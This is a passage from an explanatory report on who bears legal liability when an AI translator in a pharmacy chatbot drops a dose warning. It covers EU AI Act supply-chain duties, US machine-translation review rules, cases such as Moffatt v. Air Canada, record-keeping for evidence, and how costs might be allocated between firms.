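A firm that has paid the family can try to recover the money from the others. However, the integrator can agree in advance not to seek money from a small software company. A company that specialises in Somali translation may well be small, so the integrator could end up paying for an error it didn't make. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* advises companies to check whether their contracts deal with this "squeezed middle" between suppliers and customers. An integrator is in that position if it has promised the pharmacy accurate translations but bought the translator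 from a supplier that made no such promise.

### Suppliers' duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates companies before anyone is hurt and does not itself entitle the family to compensation. Its supply-chain rules, in Article 25, apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. A farm-advice line probably wouldn't qualify, but a medical chatbot might if, for example, it decided which patients needed emergency care.

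Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a company takes on the main legal duties if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a general system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, which gives model providers another reason to forbid medical use.

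A translation provider would more likely come under a separate paragraph about suppliers of components. Such a supplier must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, technical access and help it will supply. An integrator could use this agreement to ask for error rates on Somali medical text and advance notice of updates. The duty does not cover free, open-source components, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

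None of this binds the Finnish firms yet. Authorities began enforcing parts of the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), but the July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, an integrator gets this information only if it negotiates for it.

Real supply chains may not match the roles in the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes them as often far more complex and changeable. For instance, a customer who buys translation from Microsoft may depend on a model that OpenAI developed.

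### Human review in American health care

About 28.5 million people in the United States have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, governs how health organisations may use machine translation with them. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* gives the text. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

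- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule applies to "covered entities", which the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) lists as recipients of federal financial assistance, the health department, and bodies set up under part of the Affordable Care Act. If the pharmacy chain were American and received federal money, it would be responsible for the review. Selling the software does not by itself make a translation provider responsible under the rule, so the pharmacy would need a contract to pass the review on to the provider.

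Accuracy is essential for a limit on paracetamol doses, so the pharmacy would break the rule by showing any unreviewed translation of it, even a perfect one. A live chatbot could comply by using the pre-approved warnings described in the previous section.

The review requirement remains in force and was still in the code on 20 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in the same regulation, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) states that the other provisions remain in force.

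KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a separate new rule under which the health department no longer uses *disparate impact*, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to find discrimination under an older civil rights law. The rule could weaken protection more generally by making it harder to challenge poor language services as discrimination. It should not remove the review requirement, which does not depend on proving unequal effects.

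It is less clear how the requirement applies to newer AI. *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, concludes that the framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI translation. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that the health department describes machine translation as automated and text-based. The department's earlier proposal also mentioned tools with audio input or output, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*.

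This description fits a separate outbound translator well, but not a multilingual model that writes its answer directly in Somali, because that model produces no English text for a reviewer to compare. A pharmacy might therefore avoid the review by removing the translator, even if the Somali advice was no more reliable. It would still have a general duty to provide accurate language assistance.

### Court cases and incidents

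There seems to be no published judgment about an injury caused by a translated chatbot. The closest decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns an English-language chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy excluded claims made after the journey.

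Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. A British Columbia small claims tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt, the customer, could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's reply. A pharmacy that argued customers could check the English text displayed beside the Somali might face the same objection, and a stronger one if the customer couldn't read English.

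The decision has limited value as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal had no reason to consider the company that built the chatbot. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so a pharmacy that had tested its Somali translator thoroughly might defeat a similar claim. Careful testing would not be a defence under the EU directive, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses like the one Moffatt recovered.

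American courts have considered translation errors when deciding whether drivers consented to police searches. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a post on an interpreter's blog (rpstranslations, 2026), recounts two such cases. In one, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish, *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, was closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. The judge excluded the drugs as evidence because the driver had not clearly and voluntarily consented.

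In the second case, a Pennsylvania trooper passed a phone back and forth with a driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates. Google Translate left some answers untranslated and turned part of another into "a bear for the girl". The trooper had consent forms in his car that had been professionally translated, but he didn't use them. In 2021, a state appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence. A pharmacy would be in a similarly difficult position if it sent an unreviewed translation when approved Somali warnings were available.

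In both cases the prosecution, which had relied on the translation, bore the consequences. The courts were deciding whether the drivers had consented, so the judgments do not settle whether a translation provider must compensate anyone.

A translation error can harm the person whose words were mistranslated. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook and captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. According to reports cited by rpstranslations, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original. Facebook apologised. Both the company and the police contributed to the arrest, which an Arabic reader could have quickly prevented.

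In February 2025, automatic subtitles on the Japanese broadcaster NHK mistranslated the name of the disputed Senkaku Islands, and NHK discontinued the subtitles. They relied on Google Translate, but as in the Air Canada case, the organisation whose name was on the service took the blame.

### Records that would show where the error arose

The Finnish family would normally have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The mother's only evidence might be a screenshot. Moffatt won with a screenshot, but a caller to a voice service would not have one.

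The directive helps by giving claimants access to the firms' records. Once the family has presented a plausible claim, the court can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, in an easily understood form if necessary. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the family may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely for the court to presume it. The firm can try to rebut either presumption. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the second presumption, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows it.

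A reviewer needs four texts to find a faulty model, but these may not be enough to divide responsibility between companies, because the integrator's own program could have lost a sentence before or after translation.

| Record | What it could show in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|
| The mother's message and its English translation | Whether the answering model received the right question |
| English reply as the model wrote it | Whether it contained the dose limit |
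| English text as the translator received it | Whether the integrator's program had already lost the limit |
| Somali text as the translator returned it | Whether the translator lost it |
| Somali text as the mother saw it | Whether the app cut it off |
| Versions and settings of both models | Which translator experts should test |
| Results of automatic checks | Whether the integrator ignored a warning |

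If the limit appears in the English text the translator received but not in the Somali text it returned, the translator dropped it. If it appears in both texts but not on the mother's screen, the integrator is at fault.

Running the same text through the translator again is weaker evidence. The provider may have updated the translator, and some models produce different output each time. If the translator drops the sentence in 2% of attempts, there is about a 67% chance that 20 new attempts would all include it (0.98²⁰).

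A court would also need a qualified human translator. In *Cruz-Zamora*, translating the Spanish back into English produced "Can I find the car?", which exposed the problem. Translating back could also reveal a missing sentence, but it would not always reveal a weakened warning.

The integrator and the translation provider may each accuse the other of altering the records. They can guard against this by each storing a *hash* of every text, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits a single letter. Matching hashes would show that both firms had handled the same text, without the provider having to keep the medical conversation itself.

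Keeping records for long enough is harder. An injured person has three years to start a claim, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A service that deletes conversations after 30 days will often have no record of the one in dispute. But storing medical conversations for ten years would create a serious privacy risk, and the directive does not change data protection law. A reasonable compromise is to keep version histories and test results for the full period, delete conversations sooner, and let users save their own copies.

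A firm that keeps no records has little to disclose, so it might gain from its carelessness. The directive partly prevents this by having courts presume a defect when a product can't record its operation as the law requires. The AI Act will require such recording for high-risk systems, but not until the postponed duties apply. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reached a similar result without a special rule. When Air Canada produced no evidence about the correct fare, the tribunal assumed the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline.

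### Where responsibility should fall

The best argument for making the integrator responsible is that it can usually add a check most cheaply. Suppose the translator drops a dose limit in one in 10,000 replies about doses, and one in 100 of those errors causes an injury costing €200,000. The expected harm is:

1/10,000 × 1/100 × €200,000 = €0.20 per reply

A program that looks for missing numbers might cost €0.01 per reply and catch half the errors, saving €0.10 for each reply that contains a dose. The integrator knows which replies contain doses and can check only those. The translation provider handles every kind of text. If one text in 1,000 concerned a dose and the provider checked them all, it would spend €10 to save €0.10.

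The integrator can object that a check only catches errors, while the provider could prevent them. Suppose retraining the translator would cost €1 million and halve the number of dose limits lost in translation. It would pay for itself only after 10 million replies about doses. A single pharmacy chain may never send that many, but a provider with customers across Europe might translate that many. The provider also knows about errors that other customers have reported, and only it controls updates.

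Providers can reasonably object to unlimited liability. A missing sentence is usually harmless in a hotel review, and the provider may not know that a customer is translating information about medicines. If providers faced unlimited liability for every such use, some might drop Somali, which would hurt the people the service is meant to help. A provider could instead forbid medical use or charge more for it, but then a charity that gives health advice might be unable to use or afford the translator.

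Making both firms liable, as the directive does, suits the injured family best, because they don't need to know which firm lost the sentence and are protected if one goes bankrupt. But the firms may then fight over the cost, and the one with the weakest contract may pay instead of the one that could have prevented the error. It would be fairer for the integrator to pay for errors that a simple check would have caught, and for the provider to pay for faults it knew about and didn't disclose.

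It makes less sense to hold a nurse or health worker responsible for an error in a translation they pass on. Checking it requires reading both languages, and most people use a translator because they can't. The nurse-midwives who supported ASHABot worried about being held accountable. It makes more sense to hold the police officers in the "good morning" case responsible, because they had time to find an Arabic speaker before they arrested anyone.

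European politicians still disagree about how much liability AI developers should bear. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

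For the boy with liver damage, the product liability directive already comes close to what van Sparrentak wants, if courts treat a lost sentence as a software defect. Kokalari's answer is weaker for someone who loses a benefit because a translator changed a deadline. Neither the AI Act nor the product liability directive would compensate that person, so they would have to rely on national law, where they might need to prove that someone had been careless.
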